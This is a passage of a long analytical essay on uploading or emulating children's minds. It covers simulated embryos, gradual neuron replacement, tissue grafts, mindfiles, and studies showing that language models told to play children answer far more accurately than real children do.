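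McCluskey considers several ways children might still be uploaded. Corporations might pay a small country such as Liberia or Panama to allow uploading, but he doubts that its minimum age would go much below 16 until many people had uploaded, because other countries would object. Rich families might want to upload together. Companies might go to places where nobody enforces the law. Scanning children who had died and been frozen would avoid a murder charge, but Alcor, which freezes the dead, seemed to have only one patient under 21. He gives most of his scenarios roughly even odds and thinks it fairly likely that young ems will exist in some form.

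In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson replied that whenever older values have stood in the way of a new era's key activities, the new era has always won. He argued that the em economy would need only a small number of scans and that, because people's inclinations vary, enough of them would volunteer. If scanning children made the economy hugely more productive, the few places that allowed it would quickly dominate the rest. Other places would see this coming and allow it too, which only global coordination could prevent.

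The argument about volunteers works better for adults. An eight-year-old cannot volunteer in the ordinary sense, so a parent or guardian would have to volunteer her, and very few parents would agree to a procedure that destroys their child's brain. Hanson might answer that a few are enough. He admits that his point about culture is weaker for humans, who would live through only a few years of the em era and the transition to it, while a typical em would live through thousands.

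Hanson's claim about competition depends on how much there is to gain from scanning children. Many countries ban the cloning of human babies, and no confirmed case has appeared in the countries that don't, but cloning was never likely to make an economy dominant, as a supply of flexible young workers might. But employers in Hanson's scenario could probably get most of that gain by scanning people of sixteen or eighteen, who have finished most of puberty, need far less raising and, by his own estimate, have centuries of useful work ahead of them. Scanning an eight-year-old would be justified only if she became a much better worker than a sixteen-year-old would, and nobody could know that until someone had successfully raised a child scanned at that age.

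## An infant brain or an embryo grown in software

A scan of the eight-year-old would capture her memories, her first language and a brain close to its adult size. A scan of a newborn would capture very little of that, and a simulation that began with a fertilised egg would start with none of it. In both cases, development would have to produce almost everything that a scan of an adult copies.

### Three ways to start early

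A newborn's brain weighs a little over a quarter as much as an adult's, but the baby is already a distinct individual. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies less than three days old choose between recorded voices by changing how they sucked, and most chose their mother's. A copy of a newborn's brain would keep this early learning, along with the chance effects of its growth in the womb, which differ even between identical twins.

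But the infant's emulation would have to make new neurons, whereas the eight-year-old's could get by with roughly those she had when she was scanned. In 2014, Maren Kiessling and colleagues estimated that most granule cells in the cerebellum, the most common neurons in the human brain, form after birth. An emulation that could only rewire existing cells would leave the infant without these later cells, and she would probably have trouble learning to sit up, walk and speak clearly.

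Peter McCluskey suggests scanning late fetuses, because research on aborted fetuses faces fewer legal restrictions than research on children. He expects a late fetus's brain to be about as valuable to upload as an adult's, which seems optimistic. The fibres that carry sensory signals reach the cortex only at around 24 to 28 weeks, so much of the basic wiring would still have to form in the emulation.

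A generic human brain would have the structure that people share but nobody's memories. Nick Bostrom describes something like this in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he grades emulations by how much of the original mind they preserve. A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills and values of the person scanned. A distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work but has some non-human dispositions. A generic one is "somewhat like an infant", without the adult's skills or memories but able to learn most of what people normally learn. Bostrom thinks the first human emulation will probably not be high-fidelity.

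Bostrom's generic emulation could come from a partly failed scan of an adult brain, and it might then learn much less well than an infant. If the scan recorded which types of cell connect in each region but lost the strengths of individual synapses, the result would be an adult brain with its contents scrambled. Its critical periods would have closed, and it would lack connections that an infant still has. Adults who see for the first time after cataract surgery often never learn to see well, and deaf people who are first exposed to a sign language as adults rarely master its grammar.

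It would make more sense to model a typical newborn. The makers would have to work out how often each type of cell connects to every other type, then generate a new brain with those statistics. They couldn't average the wiring of many newborns, because a neuron in one baby has no counterpart in another.

Alan Turing had a simpler version of this idea. In 1950 he suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educate it (quoted in Proudfoot, 2017). He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". His child machine would be a simulation, since he wanted a program that learned like a child and did not require it to reproduce a child's neurons.

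The earliest starting point is conception. The software would simulate a fertilised egg as it divided, became an embryo and grew a nervous system along with the rest of its body.

### 800 megabytes or 450 terabytes

A simulation from conception seems to need far less data than a scan. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

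3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

An adult brain has 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses. If a file groups the synapses by sending neuron, it only has to name the receiving neuron for each one. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36.3 bits:

100 trillion × 36.3 bits ≈ 454 terabytes

The list of targets is almost 600,000 times the size of the genome, even without synapse strengths. Because most connections are local, the list could be encoded more compactly. If each neuron's partners were all among a million neighbours, each target would take only 20 bits, but the list would still be about 250 terabytes.

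The genome has only one bit for every 16,000 synapses, so it can't specify each connection. The same genes take part in the growth of billions of cells, and chance and experience determine much of the detail. Even the genetically identical roundworms ended up with different wiring. A perfect simulation grown from someone's genome would therefore produce a person like their identical twin, not a copy of them, however much computing power it used.

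The genome is a shorter description, but it is no easier to run, because it needs a living cell to read it, much as a compressed file needs a program to unpack it. A human egg contains ribosomes, which build proteins, along with mitochondria and thousands of kinds of protein. It also contains RNA from the mother, which directs the first divisions before most of the embryo's own genes switch on. The genome's 775 megabytes include the sequences of the egg's proteins but not how many copies of each there are, where they are or how fast they react. Software can now predict the shapes of most human proteins, but shape alone is not enough to work out how fast they react.

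A simulated embryo would also need a simulated womb. Early in pregnancy, the fetal brain depends on the mother's thyroid hormone, and severe iodine deficiency in the mother can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability. Oxygen, nutrients and hormones from the placenta would be inputs to the model, and researchers would have to measure how they change over nine months.

### McCluskey's case for simulated embryos

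McCluskey thinks there is a real chance that ems will have children through simulated sexual reproduction. Ems would keep some of the human desire for children, and human laws would be less of an obstacle because nobody would have to scan a child. He guesses that modelling an embryo's wider variety of cells, possibly including bacteria, would make the work two to five times as hard as ordinary uploading. He thinks even an extra million em-years of work would only slow an em society down a bit. A million ems running at 1,000 times human speed could do that work in under nine hours. He still expects simulated embryos to come later than adult uploads, because children take longer to earn back the investment.

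His range covers only the variety of cells, and he lists two further problems without putting numbers on them. The first is that small errors in modelling cell division could build up. A body of a trillion cells, roughly the scale of a newborn's, needs 40 rounds of doubling. If the model produced 1% too many cells in each round, the excess would multiply:

1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.49

The baby would have 49% too many cells. Real embryos correct some errors of this kind, which is why an embryo that splits in two can become two normal twins. But they don't correct all of them. For example, mutations in *ASPM*, a gene that affects how the brain's stem cells divide, can leave a person with a very small brain and a body of fairly normal size. The model would need to include the corrections that real embryos make, and its makers would need to know the limits of those corrections.

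The second problem is collecting the data. McCluskey thinks researchers would have to observe fetuses in detail finer than a single cell, though he hopes that chimpanzee embryos could supply much of the data and that a few human fetuses would be enough. Ultrasound and MRI can show a fetus's organs in the womb but not its individual cells. Embryos grown in the laboratory would be easier to observe, but British law, for example, doesn't let researchers grow a human embryo beyond 14 days, a few days before the first sign of a nervous system.

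Em researchers could not speed up a pregnancy by thinking faster. It lasts nine months, which is 750 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. If the em era lasts only a year or two, as Hanson expects, there would be time for one or two pregnancies in a row. Researchers could study many at once, but each follow-up question would take another nine months to answer. McCluskey's million em-years could therefore pass before researchers had the measurements they needed.

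McCluskey also suggests creating large numbers of simulated embryos and testing different hypotheses until one works. This would help most with early failures, such as an embryo whose neural tube never closes. Finding an error that affects only adolescents would require simulating a childhood, and some failed trials would produce brains developed enough to raise moral questions. He adds that the method would allow many experimental changes to human minds, so em society might move much faster away from what we now think of as human.

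Hanson left emulation from conception out of his scenario because it seemed to him "a substantial new capacity", and he did not feel comfortable assuming it. He agreed with McCluskey that if emulation from conception were easy enough, the em world wouldn't bother to fight organised human opposition to scanning children. His caution seems right, because a simulated embryo needs knowledge of development that better scanners alone would not supply.

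### What has grown in software so far

Researchers have simulated the chemistry of a dividing bacterium, the growth of a patch of cortex and the wiring of toy robots. No published model seems to combine these into an animal that grows from its own chemistry and then behaves.

The chemical work began with very simple cells. In 2012 Markus Covert's group published a model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which *Emerging whole-cell modeling principles and methods* (2017) describes as the first to represent the function of every characterised gene in an organism. The model combined 25 to 30 smaller models of processes such as metabolism and gene expression, according to *Virtual Cells* (2025).

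The newest result, from March 2026, is a simulation of the complete cell cycle of a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A, from birth to division about 100 minutes later. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) follows the cell in three dimensions and includes its metabolism, its growth and the copying and use of its genes. Biologists had already simplified the real cell as far as they could, leaving only the genes it needs to copy its DNA, grow, divide and perform most other functions of life (University of Illinois, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). The model doesn't derive everything from chemistry, because Thornburg and colleagues also used microscope images of real cells to constrain the growth.

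A human egg is much harder to simulate than the minimal bacterial cell JCVI-syn3A. *What it takes to solve the Origin(s) of Life* (2023) reports that JCVI-syn3A has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The egg also has roughly ten million times the bacterium's volume, and it has a nucleus and other compartments that the bacterium lacks. Even for the minimal cell, biologists did not know what every protein does or how fast it works, according to *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024).

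Models of tissue leave out most of this chemistry. In 2013 Frédéric Zubler, Rodney Douglas and colleagues simulated a single starting cell whose descendants divided, moved into the layers of a cortex and grew branches like those of real cat neurons. Every cell carried the same artificial genome, but different cells used different parts of it. The simulation showed that local rules can build a layered cortex, but Zubler and colleagues wrote those rules themselves, knowing what a cortex looks like, whereas a simulation from conception would have to derive them from DNA.

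In *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation*, Dvoretskii, Gong and colleagues (2020) connect growth to behaviour in much simpler agents called Braitenberg vehicles, imaginary robots whose sensors connect to their motors through a few artificial neurons. One of their programs generates many small networks, tests how the vehicles move around objects, then mutates and recombines the best. Another lets a vehicle learn which smells and tastes occur together. The researchers acknowledge that developmental wiring rules are often unknown, and that an earlier attempt to grow a connectome from the connection rules of an adult mouse brain showed how hard large connectomes are to grow.

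*Continual Embodied Learning Using Developmental Braitenberg Vehicles* (Alicea, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2021) describes a later design that adds artificial genes to control when neurons appear and die. It represents a critical period as a time of frequent mutations in the wiring, after which the mutation rate drops to nearly zero and learning only changes the strength of connections. Alicea and colleagues expect an early critical period to produce adult networks that are more alike. But they use made-up data to illustrate how neurons come and go, and their method resembles evolution more than growth, since an embryo does not test thousands of versions of its brain and keep the best one.

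### Jaeger's objection

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues in *The Cyborg Myth* that better models would not solve the underlying problem. He presented the argument in a talk in Vienna in February 2026. The version in Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* is subtitled "Minds are what bodies do".

Jaeger's argument starts from the difference between a computer and a cell. People supply a computer's functions by building its hardware and writing the rules for its software, but a cell makes itself. Enzymes help to assemble the chains that become proteins. The chains fold properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right acidity and concentrations, which other proteins maintain by pumping substances through the membrane. Because each process depends on the others, the cell needs food from outside but nobody has to supply its functions. Jaeger concludes that a living cell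 keeps regenerating the rules it follows, and that nobody could list in advance everything it might do. He accepts that people can simulate some of a cell's behaviour, but thinks anyone who expects a mind to result has confused the simulation with the thing it simulates.

This is a bigger problem for a simulated embryo than for an uploaded adult. Jaeger denies that a stored state x and fixed rules F, the two parts of a model in the first section's equation, can ever fully describe a living thing. Fixed rules might approximate an adult brain decently over a few days. But an embryo consists of cells making more cells, so anything missing from the rules at conception could affect all of its later growth.

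Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, not on its material. They can reply that Jaeger has put the changing rules in the wrong part of the equation. In a model detailed enough to follow molecules, F would be the laws of chemistry, which stay the same as the embryo grows. The changing proteins, membranes and active genes would be part of x.

The circularity Jaeger describes isn't obviously a barrier either, because computers can solve equations in which every quantity depends on the others. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed this kind of closed loop in lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation. Jaeger says that the biologist Robert Rosen proved mathematically that organisms and machines belong to different categories, but he also calls the result "Rosen's conjecture" and admits that it has caused much controversy.

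Even if every model misses some of what a cell could do, a simulated embryo might still grow up. It only has to become one of the many people who could have grown from that egg, since real development wouldn't turn out the same way twice. Jaeger would need to show that a mind requires the missing behaviour.

Jaeger's claim about consciousness is harder to assess. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and Jaeger thinks of simulated minds similarly. Functionalists, however, think a mind is more like a calculation, and a simulated calculation does produce the answer. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question of which biological details an emulation needs as strictly empirical, but they leave consciousness out of their survey. Jaeger thinks the design of present computers rules out sentience, so he denies that experiments could show them to be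 capable of it.

Gualtiero Piccinini's earlier chapter *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) separates three assumptions behind uploading: that realistic brain simulations are possible, that they would be conscious, and that the original person would survive as a simulation. Piccinini considers the first two implausible and the third false. Growing a mind from a simulated egg depends only on the first two, because it isn't meant to preserve an existing person.

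The functionalist reply is strongest for a model that follows individual molecules, but no existing computer could come close to running such a model of an embryo. A more practical model would use growth rules written by hand, as Zubler and colleagues' model of the cortex does. Its programmers would have to guess which of a cell's abilities matter, and Jaeger has good reason to doubt that they would guess correctly.

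## A brain replaced neuron by neuron while it grows

In gradual replacement, small devices take over from a living person's neurons. The process starts with a brain that can already grow, while a simulated embryo depends entirely on its rules of growth. The people who worked out this method had adults in mind. A child's neurons would have gone on maturing for years, so the devices that replace them may have to mature in their place.

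### The surgeon and the tiny robots

The best-known description comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, gives it the same inputs as the tissue, and adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly. The patient then presses a button that lets the program's signals override the tissue's. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer.

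Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version, which replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain would contain 860 million such clumps, so a patient who spent one second testing each would need 27 years.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a version in which tiny robots, rather than a surgeon, enter the brain and replace its neurons. Each robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns how it behaves and what it connects to, and then takes its place. The robot might leave the neuron's receptors where they are and communicate by radio with a computer that does the processing. In one of his examples, 1% of the brain is replaced each month for 100 months.

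Chalmers sets a stricter standard than Moravec, whose surgeon compares the program with the tissue as it behaves during the operation. Chalmers requires the whole brain to behave exactly as it would have without the uploading. He uses this requirement to argue that consciousness would survive the process, which is a separate question from whether the person would survive.

In an adult, copying what a neuron does now is almost the same as copying what it would have done later, but in a child the two differ. An eight-year-old who started Chalmers' 100-month replacement would finish at sixteen. A device installed in the first month would by then have to do what the original neuron would have done after years of pruning and most of puberty. Moravec's button could not test whether a device will manage this, because a device that can grow and one that can't would send the same signals on the day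 of the operation.

### Three designs for a replacement part

A neuron's output at time t depends on its inputs u, the strengths of its connections w, and which connections it has, C:

output(t) = f( u(t), w(t), C(t) )

Replacement parts, like whole emulations, can be fixed, learning or growing. A fixed part changes neither w nor C, a learning part changes w, and a growing part changes w, C and f (the way the cell responds).

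| Event in the growing brain | Fixed part | Learning part | Growing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synapse is due for pruning | Keeps it | Can weaken it to zero | Removes it |
| A new fibre arrives | Ignores it | Ignores it | Can connect to it |
| Oestrogen rises | No response | No response | Responds as the cell would |
| The neuron would have died | Keeps working | Keeps working | Shuts down |

The learning part can do some of what the growing part does, because reducing a connection's strength to zero has the same effect on the signals as removing it. But it can't form new connections, so dopamine fibres that reached the prefrontal cortex during adolescence would have nothing there to connect to.

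The growing part is difficult to build mainly because its neighbours are alive. Pruning a synapse between two artificial parts only requires deleting a table entry. But a synapse between an artificial part and a living neuron is half tissue, and the immune cells that clear such tissue respond to chemical tags. Neurons also release proteins that help their partners survive. A part that sent only electrical pulses would provide neither the tags nor these proteins, so it could disturb the development of untouched cells, as blocking ecdysone's action in the fruit fly's Kenyon cells did.

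Some of the engineering shortcuts also cause problems in a child. A radio link is almost instantaneous, so the replacement part would have to add the delay of a poorly insulated fibre and then shorten it over the years. Moravec suggests occasionally merging several clumps into one more efficient program, which works if the clumps have finished developing. In a child, the merged program would still have to track each original neuron, in case one had to lose half its connections at age fourteen.

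### 270 neurons a second

Suppose the replacement of the eight-year-old's brain takes ten years at a steady pace:

86 billion neurons / (10 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 273 neurons a second

If a device needs a day to learn how its neuron responds, about 24 million neurons have devices attached at any moment. A day might be enough for a neuron that doesn't change. If a device had to observe how its neuron changes over a year, 8.6 billion neurons, a tenth of the brain, would be under observation at once.

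If the devices are fixed parts, the region of her cortex that should steadily lose 40% of its synapses by eighteen will stop losing them once it is replaced. If the devices replace the whole region when she is eight, it keeps every synapse. If they replace it when she is thirteen, it has lost 20%, and if they replace it just before her eighteenth birthday, it has lost nearly the full 40%. Her brain would end up with regions at different stages of development, each fixed at the stage it had reached when the devices replaced it.

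Replacing neurons in random order would spread the damage more evenly. If t runs from 0 at the start of the replacement to 1 at the end, a fraction 1 − t of the neurons are still alive at time t. If a synapse stops developing only when its receiving neuron is replaced, the share of the planned pruning that still happens is the average of 1 − t, or one half. If replacing either of its two neurons stops it, the share is the average of (1 − t)², or one third. At eighteen she would have 80% of the synapses she had at eight in the first case and 87% in the second, instead of the intended 60%.

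It would be better to start with the regions that mature first. Fixed parts could replace the visual cortex at about age eleven without skipping much pruning, though the region would then stop learning. The prefrontal cortex would have to come last, some time after age eighteen.

Some small groups of cells have large effects. At this pace, the devices could replace all of the one or two thousand GnRH neurons, which start puberty, in four to seven seconds. If they did so during the neurons' childhood pause, and the replacements could not change, the replacements would stay quiet permanently. She would not go through puberty, even though her ovaries were healthy. The replacements would also need to release the hormone itself, because the right electrical activity would not be enough.

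Gradual replacement has one advantage over a scan. At thirteen, half of her neurons are still biological and still maturing, so engineers could compare the artificial neurons with living cells of the same type, in the same head and under the same hormones, and correct the rules of growth as they went. They could not do this for the scanned girl. But fewer living cells remain as errors accumulate, and none remain after eighteen, when she may still have fourteen years of development left.

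### Egan's jewel

*Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995), a science fiction short story first published in 1990, describes another way around the problem. Almost everyone in the story has a small computer, called the jewel, in their skull from early childhood. It receives all sensory input and reads the chemical messages in the blood. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and slightly rebuilds the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body and turn off the teacher. A computer then compares the outputs of the jewel and the brain for a week, after which the surgeons discard the brain.

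While the teacher is on, the jewel doesn't need a law of growth, because the brain does the growing and the teacher copies the results. At thirty the jewel has the state x of a mature brain, even if its rules F could never have produced one. Nearly three decades of perfect agreement between jewel and brain are no evidence about those rules, much as a perfect series of brain scans would not have given us the worm's rules.

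At twenty-eight, two months before his operation, the narrator tries to order apples and watches his hand order pineapples. He realises that the teacher has failed, and that he is the jewel and has never controlled the body. From then on he and the brain diverge, and he spends the remaining weeks hoping that nobody notices. Later he works out that the test lasts only a week because no jewel could match an ageing brain for long without the teacher. The designers had left out the death of neurons, since a jewel that decayed would be pointless.

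Leaving out cell death is reasonable for a switch at thirty but would be a mistake in a baby, because some cell death is part of how the brain develops. In mice, a large share of the cortex's inhibitory neurons die in the first weeks after birth. The earlier the switch, the more development the jewel's own rules have to cover. The narrator of "Closer", another Egan story that uses the device, switches at eighteen, before his prefrontal cortex has finished developing.

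The one-week test would also be wrong for a child, because slow errors in development would not have time to show. A test lasting several years would wrongly fail even a jewel with perfect rules of growth, because small chance differences would build up between it and the brain, as they do between genetically identical worms. A fair test would check whether the jewel had become one of the adults this child could have become.

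Still, the story contains good advice for anyone who wants an adult upload of someone who is now eight, which is to leave the brain in place until it has finished developing. The drawback is that the teacher has to follow a living brain closely for decades. Egan's characters rely on a theorem that sampling certain critical neurons is almost as good as monitoring all of them, but nobody has proved such a theorem.

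### An artificial part in a growing auditory system

Cochlear implants are the best evidence about what happens when a device that does not grow is connected to a nervous system that does. An implant turns sound into pulses on one or two dozen electrodes in the inner ear, replacing the function of thousands of hair cells. Surgeons can fit one in a baby partly because the cochlea is already full size at birth. Most of the remaining development happens in the brain.

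Anu Sharma, Michael Dorman and Anthony Spahr tracked that development in 2002 through a brain wave called P1, which electrodes on the scalp pick up shortly after a sound. In people with normal hearing, the delay before P1 falls from about 300 milliseconds in newborns to about 125 at age three and about 60 in adults. The team tested 104 children born deaf who had received implants between the ages of one and seventeen. Those who got them before about three and a half had a normal delay for their age within six months. Most of those who got them after seven did not, and results varied for the children in between. Sharma's group later found that the delay in late-implanted children drops at first, then levels off while still longer than normal.

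So the auditory cortex can start maturing late, but only by a few years. Curtis Ponton and Jos Eggermont found that even when it does, its development can be incomplete. In the children with implants they studied, P1 matured at a normal rate but lagged by roughly the time they had spent deaf, as if its development had paused during that time. But a later wave, N1, did not appear in children who had been deaf for at least three years before the age of six.

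The order of replacement matters too. In 2013 Karen Gordon and colleagues reported that the cortex favoured the first ear in children who had used an implant in that ear for more than about a year and a half before getting the second. Devices that replaced the neurons on one side of a child's brain before the other might cause similar imbalances.

These researchers could not randomly assign children to early or late surgery, and families who get an early diagnosis may differ in other ways. But the cut-offs fit experiments on deaf cats, where researchers controlled the timing.

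The implants give some reason to think fixed parts could work, because a crude device can support nearly normal development if it replaces something already finished and the brain using it is young enough to adapt. A brain in the early stages of gradual replacement would meet the second condition, since its living neurons could adjust to the errors of the few artificial ones. By the last stages, a brain made of fixed parts would have few neurons left that could adjust.

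### Young tissue in an old brain

The biologist Jean Hébert proposes replacing an ageing neocortex a little at a time with young, living tissue grown in the laboratory, slowly enough for the brain to move memories and other functions into it. Futurism's *Government Scientist Investigating Whether Aging Parts of Your Brain Can Be Replaced* quotes his description of "fetal-like neocortical tissue" with everything it needs to develop normally on its own. This would not produce an upload, but each graft is a growing part because its cells contain the rules of development, which a fixed part lacks. The graft does not have the old tissue's connections, so unlike a fixed part, it starts without the person's state.

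Results so far come from animals. SENS Research Foundation's *Repairing the Brain* reports that in earlier grafts into the neocortex, most of the neurons died and the survivors joined the existing circuits poorly. Hébert's team did better in mice with damaged brains. According to an Iranian news report, Tabnak's *تلاش برای کشف راه فرار از مرگ*, the grafted cells connected to the host's brain and responded to visual stimuli within a month. The report also quotes Matthew Scholz, head of the biotechnology company Oisín, who is impressed by the progress but expects the surgery to be very difficult, with severe side effects. The proposal also requires grafted cells to take over memories, which is far more than responding to visual stimuli.

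Hébert now runs FRONT, a programme launched in July 2025 by ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious medical research. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* names a group led by Sophrosyne Biosciences. The group has five years to grow grafts that imitate normal brain development inside an adult brain, and it may use only stem cells derived from adults. FRONT's aims are much narrower than Hébert's own. According to ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy*, the programme will first target strokes in the motor cortex, and its goals are grafts that reliably survive and early talks with the regulator that approves human trials. ARPA-H has not announced any results in patients.

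A mouse study published in *Nature* in September 2026 shows how much the timing of a graft matters. Its senior author, Sergiu Pașca of Stanford, said in WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that human brain cells develop at least 20 times more slowly than those of mice. In earlier experiments, the mouse's own neurons had therefore made most of their connections before the human ones had grown a few millimetres. His team bred mice that never form most of their cortex and put human tissue into the gap soon after birth. After about three months, the human tissue made up more than 90% of the cortical tissue and had sent fibres as far as the spinal cord, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*. These mice also did better on memory tasks than those with the gap left empty. A growing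 replacement part that develops at the wrong speed may thus fail, even if it is otherwise sound, unless the brain around it leaves room.

Young neurons also seem to mature on their own schedule when transplanted into an older brain. In 2010 Derek Southwell and colleagues transplanted embryonic inhibitory neurons into the visual cortex of young mice. After the normal critical period had closed, a second one opened, at about the time the new cells reached the age at which such cells usually trigger it. Sunil Gandhi's group later did the same in adult mice. If human grafts behave similarly, an adult who received one would have a patch of brain that developed like a child's but was shaped by adult experiences. Tissue grafted into a sixty-year-old's prefrontal cortex might still be pruning its synapses twenty-five years later, and it would have gone through its adolescent stage without the hormones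 of puberty.

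## A mind reconstructed from recordings and writings

Scanning a brain, growing one in software and replacing one cell by cell all depend on detailed knowledge of brain tissue. Reconstruction from records needs only a person's writings, recorded speech and test answers, so anyone can start collecting them today with a phone.

### Mindfiles and mindware

In the early 2000s the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and her organisation, Terasem, set up websites where people could store a free "mindfile", a database of their diaries, photographs, videos and answers to long personality questionnaires by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. Rothblatt calls the software that would turn the file into a mind "mindware". One of the sites, CyBeRev, asked people whether they consented to be revived as a "cyber consciousness", and whether they would like a new body later.

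Terasem treats the project as an experiment. It hypothesizes that consciousness is "immanent within mindfile psychometrics", roughly meaning that a detailed enough file contains what the right software, or mindware, would need to produce a conscious mind. Terasem accepts that nobody will know whether this is true until someone tests candidate mindware.

The experiment has not yet reconstructed a mind. Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice president of Terasem's religious movement, writes in the Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness (2025) that "no true MindWare currently exists". He suggests combining language models with ACT-R, an older program that represents human thought largely as explicit rules. Rothblatt told Communications of the ACM that even a complete data set on someone "is still not a repetition of that individual", because algorithms have to tie the data together.

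### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues' main example of a simulation is a language model trained on a diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the connections that store it, or report that it had no such memory.

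The diary simply contains too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. Novoa estimates that a strong mindfile takes about five years at twenty minutes a day:

20 minutes × 365 days × 5 years = 36,500 minutes, or about 608 hours

Someone who typed 40 words a minute for all of that time would produce about 1.5 million words, or 9 megabytes of text. The 454-terabyte list of a human brain's connections is about 50 million times as large. Video files are much bigger than text, but most of their data shows the room rather than the person.

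This comparison slightly underrates mindfiles. Human brains have a lot in common, so the file only has to record how one person differs from others, and a language model can get the rest from other people's writing. That is why the imitations can be so good, but it also means that whatever the file omits comes from other people. Two women could write the same diary even if only one remembers her grandmother's kitchen, and a model trained on that diary would be the same for both.

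### How well models imitate individuals

In the most successful attempt so far, described in *The AI interviewer*, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave a language model each person's interview. The model then predicted people's answers to a large social survey nearly as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) cites this as 85% accuracy, but the figure is relative to people's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks, a score of 85% means that the model matches about 68% of their original answers.

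Survey answers may be the easiest thing to imitate. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tested 473 adults and then ran seven simulated populations on four language models. Each simulated person's profile stated their age group and other demographics, their personality, how much they enjoyed thinking, and how likely they were to check a first intuition. Some profiles came directly from the adults and others from a statistical model of them.

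On personality questionnaires, the simulated populations resembled the real one. This is not very surprising, since the models had been given each person's traits in the profiles. The match was much worse on the reasoning tests. One question asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, but many people answer 27 cubic feet. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated person got full marks on both reasoning tests, including those described in their profiles as rarely checking their intuitions. In the runs with the other three models, between 49% and 85% got full marks, compared with under 10% of the real people. Behaviour did not match well either. When the simulated people described how they would book a restaurant or decide about a medicine, at least 8 of the 15 behaviours the researchers counted appeared too often in every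 run, by 20 percentage points or more.

These profiles were much shorter than a mindfile, so better records might improve the results. Still, the results cast doubt on Terasem's method, which relies heavily on questionnaires. A mindfile full of questionnaire answers could produce software that describes itself as the person would but makes few of the person's mistakes.

### What development could mean for a language model

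Apart from some randomness, a language model's reply depends on two things:

reply = M( W, c )

W stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The context, c, is all the text the model receives, including its instructions, any stored memories and the conversation so far. A change in either could make a reconstructed person seem to develop.

| Change | What it alters | Do current systems do it? |
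|---|---|---|
| Playing a stated age | An instruction in c | Yes, unevenly |
| Adding memories | The rest of c | Yes |
| Retraining on new records | W, whenever engineers choose | Yes |
| Maturing from within | W and the rules for changing it, on the system's own timetable | No known system |

In 2023, Park's group built a well-known example of added memories, a simulated town whose software characters kept a log of what happened to them, drew conclusions from it and made plans. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes how they cooked breakfast, went to work and passed on invitations to a party. The underlying model's weights never changed, so the characters were like someone with severe amnesia who keeps excellent notes.

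*Simulating Public Opinion* also describes CharacterBot, a model trained on the collected writings of the Chinese author Lu Xun. It preserved his style and views better than simpler methods. Engineers could train such a model on his early work first and add the later work in stages, and its opinions would probably shift as his did. But the shifts would come from what Lu Xun wrote as he himself grew older, and his writings end with his death in 1936.

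The closest thing to maturation happens during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison between human brains and versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The model's representations of language at first resembled those found in children and later included ones found only in adults. Training ends before anyone uses the finished model, and asking it to play a six-year-old doesn't bring back an earlier version.

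### Models that play children

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 write the child's lines in 1,296 conversations between a parent and a child aged one to six. In one task, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The parent asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children of four and a half understand that Maxi doesn't know about the move.

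Older simulated children generally answered correctly more often and used more complex language. But GPT-4 usually got the chocolate question right even when playing a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is correct as well as a good imitation of a toddler's speech. In another conversation, a simulated two-year-old gave the correct answer, and the model added a note explaining that answer as a typical two-year-old's mistake.

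Both models are now old, but better models still have the same problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 on reading tests. The pupils gave 71,789 answers in all and got 69% right. The models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, got between 96% and 99%. Newer and more capable models were generally further from the pupils, and random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

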